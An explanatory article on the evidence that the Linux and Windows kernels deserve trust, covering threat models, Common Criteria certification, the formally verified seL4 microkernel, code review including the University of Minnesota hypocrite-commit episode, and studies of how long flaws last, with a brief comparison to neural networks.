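# Why the Linux and Windows Kernels Are Relied On as Trusted, and How the Evidence for Them Compares with What Can Be Had for a Neural Network

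## What it means for a kernel to be trusted

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with full hardware privilege and separates programs and users from one another. It controls when each program runs on the processor, which memory it may access, and which files and devices it may use. Most servers and every Android phone use the Linux kernel, and most office and home PCs use the Windows kernel. The security of most computers depends on one of these two kernels, even though each has millions of lines of code and its developers fix security flaws in it every month.

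Security engineers call a kernel in that position "trusted", meaning that people depend on it, whether or not it deserves their trust. Deciding whether it does takes evidence. To judge that evidence, and whether similar evidence could be gathered for a neural network, readers need to know what a kernel does and what its makers claim about it.

### One request to read a file

A modern processor has at least two modes. In user mode, where ordinary programs run, code cannot use some instructions or access most of the memory. Kernel mode has no such restrictions. When a program in user mode needs something from outside its own memory, it has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call.

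Suppose that Ana, one of several people with an account on a shared Linux machine, looks at a text file in an editor.

1. The editor first asks the kernel to open the file. The kernel compares the permissions stored with the file against the identity of the user for whom the editor runs. If Ana may read the file, the kernel returns a small number, a file descriptor, which stands for the open file from then on.
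2. To read, the editor places four values in the processor's registers: the number of the "read" call, the file descriptor, an address in its own memory where the data should go, and the number of bytes it wants. Then it executes a special instruction.
3. That instruction switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an entry point that the kernel fixed when the machine started. The editor cannot pick a different one.
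4. The kernel checks that the descriptor belongs to this program and permits reading, and that the address lies in the program's own memory. Without the address check, a program could get the kernel to overwrite itself.
5. File-system code works out where the bytes are. If no copy is in memory already, a driver (the code that operates one kind of device) instructs the disk to fetch them, and the kernel runs other programs in the meantime.
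6. The kernel copies the bytes into the editor's memory and returns the processor to user mode.

Windows works in much the same way. Its programs hold "handles" where Linux programs hold descriptors, and the system applies its access rules when a process creates a handle, as Microsoft's *Windows security model* explains to driver writers.

### Why every driver matters

The entry code, the file-system code and the disk driver all run in kernel mode and share the same memory. A kernel built this way, such as Linux, is called monolithic. Windows also runs its core services and most of its hardware drivers together in kernel mode, so although textbooks often class it as a hybrid, the difference matters little for security.

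A flaw in any loaded driver can undo protections that have nothing to do with that driver. For example, a webcam driver might copy a program's request into a 64-byte space in memory without checking the length, so that a longer request overwrites the memory next to it. The kernel records which user each running program belongs to, and an attacker who can direct the overflow into that record can change the user number to zero, which on Linux means the all-powerful root account. The permission check on Ana's file still runs as written, but it now relies on a false identity. Windows has a partial exception in Virtual Secure Mode, which uses a layer beneath the kernel to keep some code and data out of the ordinary kernel's reach.

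The amount of code in this shared space therefore matters. Linux source code is public, so anyone can count it. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, by a writer who signs as sk, reports totals from 40.4 to 43.2 million lines, using four counting tools on the first test version of Linux 7.2 in June 2026. The lowest total comes from a tool that skips a class of hardware-description files by default, and the highest from one that counts every line of every file. About 32 million of the lines are code, and most of the rest are comments or blank lines. *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (it-daily, September 2026) gives a figure of more than 41 million, which is within that range.

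No single machine runs all of the Linux kernel's code. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the source is drivers, and sk puts the code for AMD's graphics chips alone at about 6.35 million lines. Manufacturers leave out what a device does not need, and the kernel loads many drivers only when it finds the matching hardware. A phone uses something like four million lines, around a tenth of the total. That figure is a better guide than the total to how much code the phone's security depends on, although an attacker who can make the kernel load a dormant driver increases it.

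There is no comparable count for Windows. Its source is closed, so outsiders cannot repeat the count, and the commonly quoted figures of tens of millions of lines refer to the whole operating system, including its desktop, libraries and bundled programs. Microsoft's document defining the Windows security boundaries does not give the kernel's size.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Much of the vocabulary comes from the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), a standard known as the Orange Book. It uses "trusted" in two ways. A trusted computer system has safeguards sufficient for it to process a range of sensitive or classified information at the same time, which implies that somebody has judged them sufficient. Trusted software is the software portion of the trusted computing base, whatever its quality.

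The second use fits Linux and Windows. A component is trusted if its failure can break the system's security policy, the rules about who may do what. It is trustworthy if there is evidence that it will not fail in that way. A kernel remains trusted even after someone finds a serious hole in it, because the machine still has nothing else to enforce its rules.

Engineers use "assurance" to mean the confidence that such evidence supports. Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* defines it as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. The estimate can draw on how people built and maintain the system, who they are, and records such as failure rates, bug reports, breach reports and insurance claims. Assurance defined this way is a matter of degree and always concerns a specific kind of failure. Even good evidence that a kernel rarely crashes is weak evidence that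 it will withstand an attacker.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure can break the security policy. Defining it is useful because enforcement of the policy does not depend on anything outside it. If the base works, a fault in Ana's editor may destroy Ana's files but cannot expose another user's. The Department of Defense warned that the more code the base contains, the harder it is to be confident that it enforces the policy under all circumstances.

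That warning goes back to a study that James P. Anderson's company (no connection with *Security Engineering*) wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. The study introduced the reference monitor, an abstract gatekeeper that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data or another program. As the Department of Defense recounts, a real mechanism that does this job has to meet three requirements:

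- nobody can tamper with it
- it checks every access, without exception
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test, with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete.

The third requirement supports the other two, because without a complete analysis nobody knows whether an attacker can alter the mechanism or bypass it. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, was already too big to analyze completely at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Linux on a phone has four million lines of code, more than ten times that number, and one line of source code usually becomes several instructions.

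By 1985 the Department of Defense had relaxed the third requirement, on size, because it wanted manufacturers to offer trusted systems widely. Its criteria also admitted systems whose protection mechanism was too large or complex to meet that requirement in full. Where developers had added security to an existing system, the trusted computing base covered much of that system and evaluators had to rely on test results. The department reasoned that no test of something so complex can be exhaustive and that a later attack might always succeed, so it confined such systems to the lower classes of its criteria. Linux and Windows have the same difficulty. Each checks access at well-defined points, but nobody can promise a complete analysis of several million lines of code that all share one memory. Researchers have avoided this difficulty by producing mathematical proofs for some kernels, but those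 kernels are far smaller.

### What the developers say they will defend

A claim of trustworthiness needs a stated policy to measure against, and for most of its history Linux had no single document that set one out. The kernel developer Willy Tarreau proposed one in May 2026, in *Documentation* (2026). Automated bug-finding tools were producing a growing number of security reports, most of which described ordinary bugs, and he wanted to distinguish those from security bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman's slides from the same year, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, still described the threat model as only starting to be written down.

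The resulting page, Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model*, gives two groups of default guarantees. The first separates users, so Ana can keep her stored files, her programs' memory and their communications private from other ordinary users of the machine. The second limits what users can do without capabilities, the special permissions into which Linux divides the administrator's power. A user without elevated capabilities may not alter the kernel's memory or settings, acquire further capabilities, or make the machine unusable for others. Intercepting other users' network traffic requires its own capability.

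These guarantees depend on the hardware behaving according to its specification. When a processor leaks data between programs through a design flaw, the developers usually add a workaround, but they describe it as a best effort and not as a guarantee. They also leave much to the administrator, who has to install updates, set permissions sensibly and take responsibility for any storage medium that he or she attaches. Under these assumptions the Linux kernel documentation does not count the following as vulnerabilities, although the developers still want to hear about them:

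- bugs that affect only outdated kernels, experimental features or drivers from outside the official source
- anything the root user does with powers that root already has
- attacks that work only in laboratory conditions, or need billions of attempts
- ways round a hardening measure (a change that makes flaws more difficult to exploit without removing them) that lead to no demonstrated attack
- attacks that need physical access to the machine, unless its owner has configured it to resist them.

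Tarreau's May version excluded malicious file-system images and fake USB devices as separate cases. The current text replaces these with a general rule that a driver need only cope with devices and media that follow their specification, unless its documentation describes it as hardened against hostile input. If a malicious USB stick exploited a flaw in a driver without such documentation, the user would call it an attack, but the kernel developers would treat the flaw as a regular bug and fix it as one. Any count of Linux vulnerabilities therefore depends on which bugs the developers classify as security bugs.

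Since 2018, Microsoft has published a list of security boundaries for Windows. It names ten, including those between the network and the device, between user programs and the kernel, between one user and another, and between one virtual machine and another. If a reported flaw defeats the purpose of a boundary or security feature, and Microsoft judges it severe enough, the company intends to issue an update or guidance for supported versions "where commercially reasonable".

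The Linux and Windows policies agree on the central cases and differ at the edges.

| Situation | Linux kernel documentation | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user's program alters kernel memory | Security breach | Breach of the kernel boundary |
| A user reads another user's private files | Security breach | Breach of the user boundary |
| An administrator tampers with the kernel | Not a vulnerability | Not a breach for the main kernel; a breach for the separate Secure Kernel |
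| Someone works out the kernel's randomised memory layout and gains nothing more | Weakness, not a vulnerability | No update by default |
| A thief takes a switched-off computer | Out of scope unless the owner has set up a defence | Covered where BitLocker encrypts the disk |

Microsoft places administrators inside the trusted computing base because they can switch off its protections anyway. It also does not treat ordinary Windows Server containers, which package programs separately but share one kernel, as a barrier between hostile customers. For that it recommends containers isolated by Hyper-V, its virtual-machine system. By Microsoft's own account, then, a company that rents out computing space cannot rely on the shared kernel alone to separate hostile customers.

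An outsider can learn from both policies what the makers regard as a failure and what they intend to fix, but the policies are not evidence that the boundaries hold.

### Terms for flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the security policy forbids. Four related terms recur in the records of such flaws:

- **CVE** stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and also for a single numbered entry in it. For Linux a dedicated team assigns the numbers, separately from the security team that handles private reports, as Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* explains. An entry records that a flaw exists, whether or not anyone has ever used it.
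- **KEV** is the catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. It lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, so it is much shorter.
- A **zero-day** is a vulnerability for which no fix existed when someone found or used it.
- **Local privilege escalation** is a step from an ordinary account on a machine to full control of it. The webcam driver above would allow one. The attacker needs a foothold first, for example through a malicious app or a stolen password, and the kernel flaw then supplies the rest.

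### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights, of which large language models have billions or more. Its input is a list of numbers *x*. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights *W*, adds a second set of weights *b* and applies a fixed function *f*. The result, *f*(*Wx* + *b*), becomes the input to the next layer, and the last layer's result is the output. In a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Developers write the code that does this arithmetic, but training sets the weights. The weights start out random. For each batch of examples, a training program computes the error *L* between the network's output and the desired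 output, then changes each weight *w* slightly to reduce the error, replacing *w* with *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. A programmer can point to the lines in a kernel that compare Ana's identity with the permissions on a file, but no developer wrote such lines in a network, where a rule such as "do not reveal this file" is present, if at all, only as an effect of the weights on the output.

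## Reliance by necessity, certificates and the verified alternative

People rely on Linux and Windows largely because they need a computer and have few kernels to choose from. In steps, the argument is this:

1. Every program on an ordinary computer depends on a kernel, because only the kernel can give it memory, files and devices.
2. People want particular programs and particular hardware, and developers have written most of those programs and drivers for Windows, Linux or Apple's kernel.
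3. No other kernel runs the same programs on the same hardware.
4. Anyone who wants those programs and that hardware therefore has to rely on one of the three.

The second and third steps depend more on the market than on a technical limit. A new kernel starts without drivers or applications, and few companies will write them for a kernel that has no users. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) argue for replacing kernels like Linux and Windows, but they accept the conclusion that on the systems people have now, there is "no choice but to trust the whole OS".

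The argument explains the reliance without justifying it. If Linux had twice as many exploitable flaws, all four steps would still hold and people would still depend on it, so the argument is not evidence of how good the kernel is. At most it supports a practical decision. A hospital whose scanners need Windows may reasonably use it and accept the risk, but it needs evidence about Windows itself to judge how large the risk is and which records to keep off the machine.

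Governments have tried to obtain such evidence from independent evaluators. In January 2000 a US committee for national security systems began to require an evaluation of every product that handles national security information, according to *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), which defends the scheme. Evaluators had to use a standard called the Common Criteria.

### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

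The Common Criteria became an international standard in 1999 and replaced both the Orange Book's ratings and their European counterpart. The manufacturer sponsors an evaluation, an accredited laboratory carries it out, and a national body issues the certificate. Three terms are needed to read one:

- A **Protection Profile** sets out the security requirements for a class of product, such as operating systems, together with the threats and assumptions behind them.
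- A **Security Target** is the manufacturer's statement of which product, in which configuration, meets which requirements.
- An **Evaluation Assurance Level**, from EAL1 to EAL7, expresses how thoroughly the laboratory checked that statement.

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) means little without the requirements the product was evaluated against. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gives a contrived example: a customer needs a program that paints the screen black, and a supplier offers one with an EAL4 certificate that very reliably paints it red.

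Windows 2000 received its EAL4 certificate in October 2002. At that level, evaluators study the specification of the security functions, the manuals, the high-level and detailed design, and a sample of the source code. They check some of the developer's test results, run their own tests, and look for vulnerabilities that an attacker with "low attack potential" could exploit. They also visit the development site. According to Microsoft's *Overview* of the certificate, the laboratory, SAIC, also assessed the company's procedures for tracking and correcting security flaws, which added "Flaw Remediation" to the rating. Microsoft did not claim that certified products are free of vulnerabilities.

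The certificate applied to Windows 2000 with its third service pack and one further patch, on a list of Compaq and Dell computers. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reports that the evaluators left out e-mail services, web-based applications, firewall functions and remote terminal sessions, among other things. The Security Target also assumed that the same administrators controlled the whole network the machine was connected to. The magazine concluded that the certified system was "securable", meaning that a competent administrator could make it secure by following the published configuration.

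Sun's Solaris had held EAL4 since November 2000, and Microsoft obtained it again for Windows XP and Server 2003 in 2005. Linux had no certificate in early 2003, when its supporters were preparing for EAL2, but Red Hat and SUSE later obtained EAL4 for their commercial versions. Many systems stopped at EAL4 for an economic reason. *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Hughes, 2002) quotes the standard's description of EAL4 as the highest level that a manufacturer is likely to find affordable for an existing product line. Higher levels require security engineering from the start of the design.

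### The objection to the Windows 2000 certificate

The first of Shapiro's two complaints was about the requirements. Microsoft had chosen the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which was designed for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to break in, and which explicitly excluded determined and well-funded attackers. In Shapiro's paraphrase, the owner of such a system should not connect it to the Internet, use e-mail on it, or install software from anyone not fully trusted. He conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix-like systems such as Linux were no better in this respect, though harder to penetrate.

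His second complaint was that EAL4 measures paperwork. He wrote that evaluators at this level inspect essentially none of the code, and he compared the process to an audit in which the accountant checks that the documents are all there but never adds up the figures.

Shapiro overstated his second point. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* quotes the evaluation method, which does require evaluators to sample the code. If they find cause for concern, they should keep sampling until they are confident. But the method leaves the size of the sample to their judgement, so a reader of the certificate cannot tell how much of the Windows code they read. Shapiro gave a milder account on a mailing list, in *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), where he explained that EAL4 evaluators, unlike those at EAL3, examine the design documents and check that these address the profile's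 requirements.

The defender agreed with the first complaint. He replied that nobody had claimed the profile was sufficient for a machine on the Internet, that it descended from a class of the 1985 Orange Book, and that buyers should read the Security Target before they rely on a level. Hughes pointed out that the profile contains the phrase "moderate level of risk". Shapiro advised reading "moderate" as "low", since the word dated from a time when few machines were permanently connected. When Adam Shostack objected that businesses considered EAL4 systems good enough to deploy, Shapiro agreed that they did but said they were wrong, because attackers routinely broke into those systems. Both sides therefore accepted that the certificate covered less than most buyers wanted to know.

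### What the current profile requires

By 2007 the scheme had little support, even among companies that used it. Wesley Higaki, director of product certification at the security company Symantec, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), "We're just going through the motions." The US body responsible for the scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), published a heavily revised profile for operating systems in 2015. The edition used for current Windows versions is NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022).

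The profile deals with Shapiro's first complaint better than its predecessor did. Its threats include network attacks and a local attack. The local attack, as Aurora quotes it in a draft for the European standards body ETSI, is a compromised application sending maliciously formatted input to the operating system through unprivileged system calls, which is how an attacker uses a kernel flaw. The profile still assumes a trustworthy hardware platform, a "proper user" and a "proper administrator".

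The examination has become shallower since 2002. sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3*, an entry in a database of certificates, lists the level as EAL1. Its assurance requirements cover a basic specification of the interfaces, the manuals, version control, timely security updates, independent testing and a vulnerability assessment. They don't include the design documents or a sample of the source code, both of which EAL4 evaluators had to examine in 2002.

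Spain's Centro Criptológico Nacional (CCN) issued such a certificate for Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, after an evaluation by the laboratory DEKRA. The official notice, BOE (2025), published on December 17, 2025, gives the assurance level as "PP compliant", with no number. According to the CCN report, the certified configuration includes all critical updates as of July 1, 2025. By the day of the notice, Microsoft had published more than five months of further fixes, so an up-to-date machine was already running code the laboratory had not tested. The certificate is evidence that, under the stated assumptions, an outside laboratory followed a known procedure and found that the security functions worked as described. It is weak evidence about flaws in millions of lines of kernel code that the procedure does not require anyone to read.

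### A kernel with a proof

At EAL7, the top of the scale, evaluators expect mathematical verification of key parts of the system. Shapiro hoped to reach that level with EROS, his own research system. EROS did not come into common use, but it influenced seL4, the first general-purpose kernel whose code was proved to meet its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the design and the proof in *seL4*.

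seL4 is a microkernel. It keeps in kernel mode only the functions that have to be there, such as switching between programs, controlling access to memory and passing messages. Drivers, file systems and network code run as separate programs in user mode, each with only the permissions it needs. The 2009 version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the processor's own instructions in readable form. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the current size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

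The proof treats the kernel as a machine that moves from state to state, and describes it at three levels of detail. The abstract specification *A* gives the effect of each system call. The executable specification *E* adds the data structures and algorithms. The third, *C*, is the C program itself. To connect *C* with *E*, the researchers defined a relation *R* that pairs states of the program with states of the specification. They then proved that *C* refines *E*, which means that whenever *R* pairs *s* with *σ* and the program can move from *s* to *s′*, the specification can move from *σ* to some *σ′* that *R* pairs with *s′*. A program that starts in a paired state can therefore never do anything that the specification does not allow, however long it runs. A second proof shows that *E* refines *A*, so *C* also refines *A*. Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, checked the reasoning.

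If the proof's assumptions hold, this result means that the kernel never crashes, never enters an endless loop and never lets a user program overflow one of its buffers. In the model, user programs may do anything with the memory they can reach, so the guarantee covers malicious programs, which the profile for Windows 2000 had put largely out of scope.

The work also provides a rare measurement of the defects that ordinary use misses. Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and developers were adapting it to another processor. Those activities uncovered 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered another 144 in the program's 8,700 lines. In the earlier stage, the design errors were mainly missing checks on input from user programs, hidden side effects and unjustified assumptions. A programmer could likewise forget to check the address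 that Ana's editor supplies.

A proof of this kind leaves open whether the specification itself is what users want. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the code might reproduce a mistake in the specification exactly, although the specification is a third of the length of the code and easier to reason about. To narrow that gap, the team later proved that seL4 can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. They also showed for some processors that the compiled binary matches the C code, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe, so that users no longer have to trust the compiler. What remains is a list of assumptions, which the project publishes in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

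- Some 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel, which means that somebody has to verify their drivers.
- Secrets do not leak through channels that the model omits, above all differences in timing. The project knows that this is false of real hardware, and claims confidentiality only for the channels in the model.

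The proofs also have gaps in coverage. In March 2026 Heiser reported that they applied only to a single processor core, whereas nearly all phones and PCs have several. Work on verifying a multi-core arrangement was in progress, and he expected the proof for a version with strict control of processor time in 2027.

The effort needed for verification is easier to state for seL4 than for almost any other software. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into work specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team doing the same for a new kernel would need 8 person-years for code and proof together, twice the estimated effort of building a kernel of that size conventionally. The proof had 200,000 lines in 2009 and has since grown to well over a million.

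### How many Linux flaws would the design have stopped?

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure what Linux users lose by not having a microkernel. They took all 115 Linux CVEs rated critical as of late 2017, meaning a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. They imagined a flawless application that needs the network, stored files and the display, running on an operating system built on seL4 with all the functions of Linux. For each flaw, they asked what an attacker could still do to that application. Two of the three researchers judged each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements.

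Three entries gave too little information. The other 112 divided as follows.

| What the attacker could do to the application | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, on any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| Nothing, provided the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Only stop a service it uses | 19 | 17% |
| Read or alter some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| As much as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the first row was in a driver for wireless peripherals, which treated a negative number as a very large one and copied too much data from the network into memory. On Linux, that could give an attacker control of the whole kernel, while on a microkernel the attacker would control little beyond the driver. The last row includes a phone's touchscreen driver through which an attacker could replace the unsigned software that runs before the kernel starts, and no kernel design helps against that attack.

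The paper's conclusions rest mainly on two figures, 40% of the flaws eliminated and 96% no longer critical. The 40% figure is more informative, because the 96% includes the 43 flaws that would still let an attacker read or alter data.

Both figures are also judgements by people with a stake in the answer. Heiser is one of seL4's creators, and the paper does not report how often the two judges disagreed. The alternative system did not exist, so the count leaves out the flaws its own drivers and file systems would have had. The analysis assumes an application that encrypts its files and network traffic so that it need not depend on the services beneath it, and the paper acknowledges that most present applications do not do this. Some choices work against the paper's case, such as counting any attack on the display as harmful and taking the worst reading of each flaw. The reported statistical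 uncertainty of about nine percentage points does not cover bias in the classification. Independent researchers could repeat the exercise, since the paper gives the verdict on every CVE. Until they do, the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Why seL4 has not displaced Linux

seL4 is in real use. It has protected autonomous aircraft for years, and at the DEF CON security conference in 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited visitors to take over a drone that ran it. None succeeded, though a conference challenge tests a system for days and not against a patient attacker. According to Heiser, the kernel also runs in national security systems, in an aircraft communication product and in electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024.

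In all of these, one organisation chooses the hardware and writes or selects the software. The third step of the argument from necessity fails there, because nobody needs to run an office suite or plug in an unknown printer. The step still holds on a general-purpose computer. seL4 by itself has no file system, networking or drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Building a good system on it takes expertise that few people have. Most successful projects so far either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university.

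The standard objection to microkernels was once that they were slow, since a request to a service takes at least twice as many switches between user and kernel mode as on Linux. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimates the overhead at about 4% for a busy workload. This is an advocate's calculation from assumed values, but it suggests that missing software is now a larger obstacle than speed.

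Several groups are trying to supply the software. Heiser's university is building LionsOS, a system for embedded devices that runs on seL4. Its Ethernet driver has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. If a device has no new driver, LionsOS can run the Linux one inside a virtual machine. This prevents the driver from taking over the rest of the system, but users still rely on Linux code for that device. Most LionsOS components have fewer than 500 lines, and Heiser expects a full verification of the system in 2027. If it succeeds, the proof will cover a small operating system as well as its kernel, but not a system that could replace Windows on an office PC.

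The other way to combine proof with compatibility would be to verify Linux itself. In *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), Heiser called that "completely out of the question", because the effort of verification grows with the square of the size. Nobody has tested that rule near the size of Linux, and dividing a system into separate modules can slow that growth, but a kernel whose parts all share one memory is hard to divide. Proof has so far been practical only for kernels of around ten thousand lines. Even if the effort grew in proportion to size, seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 7,500 verified lines would mean nearly 6,000 person-years for the four million lines in a phone. The team would also have to keep revising the proof as the developers changed the code.

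## Code review and how long flaws survive it

Without a proof, the developers of Linux and Windows rely first on reading each other's changes. Linux developers do this in public, so outsiders can see who read a change, what they objected to and, years later, what they missed.

### From mailing list to release

Suppose Ravi, a volunteer developer, notices the missing length check in the webcam driver and writes a patch, a short text that lists the lines to add and remove.

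1. Ravi describes the problem, names the earlier change that caused it in a line beginning "Fixes:", and adds a "Signed-off-by" line with his name. He emails the patch to the maintainers of the media drivers and to their public mailing list.
2. Other developers reply with questions and objections, and Ravi may have to send several versions. Anyone who has checked the patch and is happy with it can offer a "Reviewed-by" line.
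3. A maintainer adds the patch to the media drivers' own copy of the source, with a further sign-off.
4. A new release of Linux comes out every nine or ten weeks. In the first two weeks of each cycle, maintainers ask Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and controls its main copy, to merge what they have collected. He then publishes test versions, usually weekly, and accepts mostly fixes until the release is ready.
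5. Once the fix is in Torvalds's copy, Kroah-Hartman and the other maintainers of the stable releases can copy it into older versions that they still support.

A sign-off is mainly a legal statement. Ravi certifies that he wrote the patch or has the right to submit it under the kernel's licence, and the maintainer's sign-off records that they handled the patch. Neither of them vouches for its security. A reviewer who adds a "Reviewed-by" line goes further by stating that they have examined the change, think it worth having and know of no serious problem with it, but they give no guarantee.

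A Linux release usually contains well over 10,000 patches, and in recent releases roughly half carry a "Reviewed-by" line. Maintainers normally look at a patch before they apply it, so someone may have read the other half too. But nobody records how long reviewers spent or whether they thought about attackers.

Microsoft's counterpart is the Security Development Lifecycle, which its product teams have had to follow since 2004. Its practices include working out likely attacks at the design stage, running tools that search the code for known kinds of mistake, and doing a final security review before release. Microsoft also requires someone other than the author to review each change. Some governments and large customers can inspect Windows source code under confidentiality agreements, but Microsoft does not publish its review discussions or the history of its code. Outsiders therefore cannot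 count how many patches reviewers rejected or how many years a flaw went unnoticed, and the measurements that follow exist only for Linux.

### Deliberately bad patches

A saboteur could use the same route as Ravi. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers would notice, using what they called "hypocrite commits". A commit is a change recorded in the source code's history, and a hypocrite commit fixes a small bug but introduces a worse one.

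The University of Minnesota's *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* explains the researchers' procedure. With a tool that analyses code without running it, they looked for three "immature vulnerabilities", places where some but not all of the conditions for a vulnerability existed. Each was close to a real minor bug, and a patch for that bug could supply the missing condition. For example, a function might waste memory by failing to release a block after an error, while other code goes on using the block. A patch that releases the block stops the waste, but the other code then uses memory that the kernel may have reassigned.

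According to LWN, a news site about Linux development, the researchers sent five patches from two accounts under false names. One was an ordinary bug fix they sent from the wrong account by mistake. Another was meant to be harmful, but they made an error in the bug and the patch was valid. The other three contained real bugs. Maintainers rejected all three, though not always because of the bug.

Three rejections are very weak evidence about sabotage. If each such patch had a 50% chance of being accepted, reviewers would still reject all three one time in eight. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result excludes only acceptance rates above about 63%, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and twenty independent attempts with a 10% chance of success each would give an 88% chance of at least one success. The experiment used unknown accounts, so it could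 not test how closely reviewers read a patch from someone they have worked with for years.

Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper from a security conference. In the withdrawal letter, they admitted that it had been "inappropriate and hurtful" to experiment on the kernel community and waste reviewers' effort without their knowledge, and that they should have asked community leaders for approval first. Readers debated how serious the breach was in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One of four researchers who had complained to the conference argued that wasted time is a harm and that the work needed informed consent. Another reader found the comparison with medical experiments exaggerated, and pointed out that a real attacker would not have disclosed the patches. The risk of such attacks is a reason to test reviewers, but not to keep the test secret from everyone,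 because a few leading developers could have approved it without warning the rest.

The dispute became public in April 2021, when another developer at the university sent a faulty patch from an experimental analysis tool. Kernel developers suspected more sabotage, and Kroah-Hartman posted 190 patches to undo the university's earlier work. According to LWN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, reviewers then found most of that work acceptable, and 42 removals were still planned by the end of the month.

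The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board organised a fuller check. About 85 developers took part, and board member Kees Cook reported that they re-reviewed 435 commits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. They judged 349 correct and 64 wrong. Of the wrong ones, 39 still needed fixing and later changes had already fixed 25. The remaining 22 commits no longer mattered or fell outside the inquiry.

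The re-review is better evidence about code review than the experiment that led to it. Maintainers had accepted all of these commits, which contributors had apparently sent in good faith, and about 15% of those the developers could judge were faulty. The rate may not hold for Linux as a whole, since the university's patches mostly dealt with obscure problems that few people could test. An attacker also can't necessarily exploit a faulty patch.

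### How old a flaw is when somebody fixes it

When reviewers miss a flaw, the source history can later show how long it remained in the kernel. In 2010 Jonathan Corbet, LWN's editor, examined 80 Linux CVEs and found that the flaws had lasted about five years on average. Kees Cook repeated the analysis with 557 CVEs in *Security bug lifetime* (2016). Ubuntu's kernel team had already tried to identify the change that introduced each flaw, and the Ubuntu security team's CVE tracker listed that change beside the fix, so Cook only had to look up the release for each and subtract the dates.

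Cook again found that flaws lasted about five years on average. The average was 5.0 years for 186 flaws of low severity, 5.2 for 334 of medium severity and 6.4 for 34 of high severity. The two critical flaws had lasted an average of 3.3 years. Some of these figures are too low because the version history he used begins in 2005, and any older flaw counts as dating from then.

Tracing flaws by hand limits the size of such a study. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated the dates automatically for 11 open-source projects, including 1,473 Linux CVEs that they could link to a fix. For the lines that a fix removed, and for lines next to those it added, they looked up the commit that had last changed them. If commit *i*, with date *dᵢ*, came up *bᵢ* times, they estimated the date on which the flaw entered as a weighted average:

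*d* = Σ *bᵢdᵢ* / Σ *bᵢ*

In a test on 1,171 CVEs whose origin was known, the method overstated the average lifetime by 117 days, and by 163 days for those in Linux. The errors for single flaws had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the estimate is of little use for any one flaw, but the errors mostly cancel across a large group. For Linux, the mean lifetime was 1,733 days (4.7 years) and the median was 1,364 days (3.7 years). Four of the five longest-lived flaws of known origin were in Linux, and each had lasted more than 13 years.

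Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used "Fixes:" lines like the one in Ravi's patch to collect 125,183 pairs of a fix and the change that caused the bug. She kept 123,696 after removing pairs with unusable dates. Half of the bugs lasted less than about eight months, but 13.5% lasted more than five years.

| Study | Sample | Mean | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
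| Corbet, 2010 | 80 CVEs | about 5 years | – | – |
| Cook, 2016 | 557 CVEs | about 5 years | – | – |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2022 | 1,473 CVEs | 4.7 years | 3.7 years | over 13 years |
| Qu, 2026 | 123,696 bugs of all kinds | 2.1 years | 0.7 years | 20.7 years |

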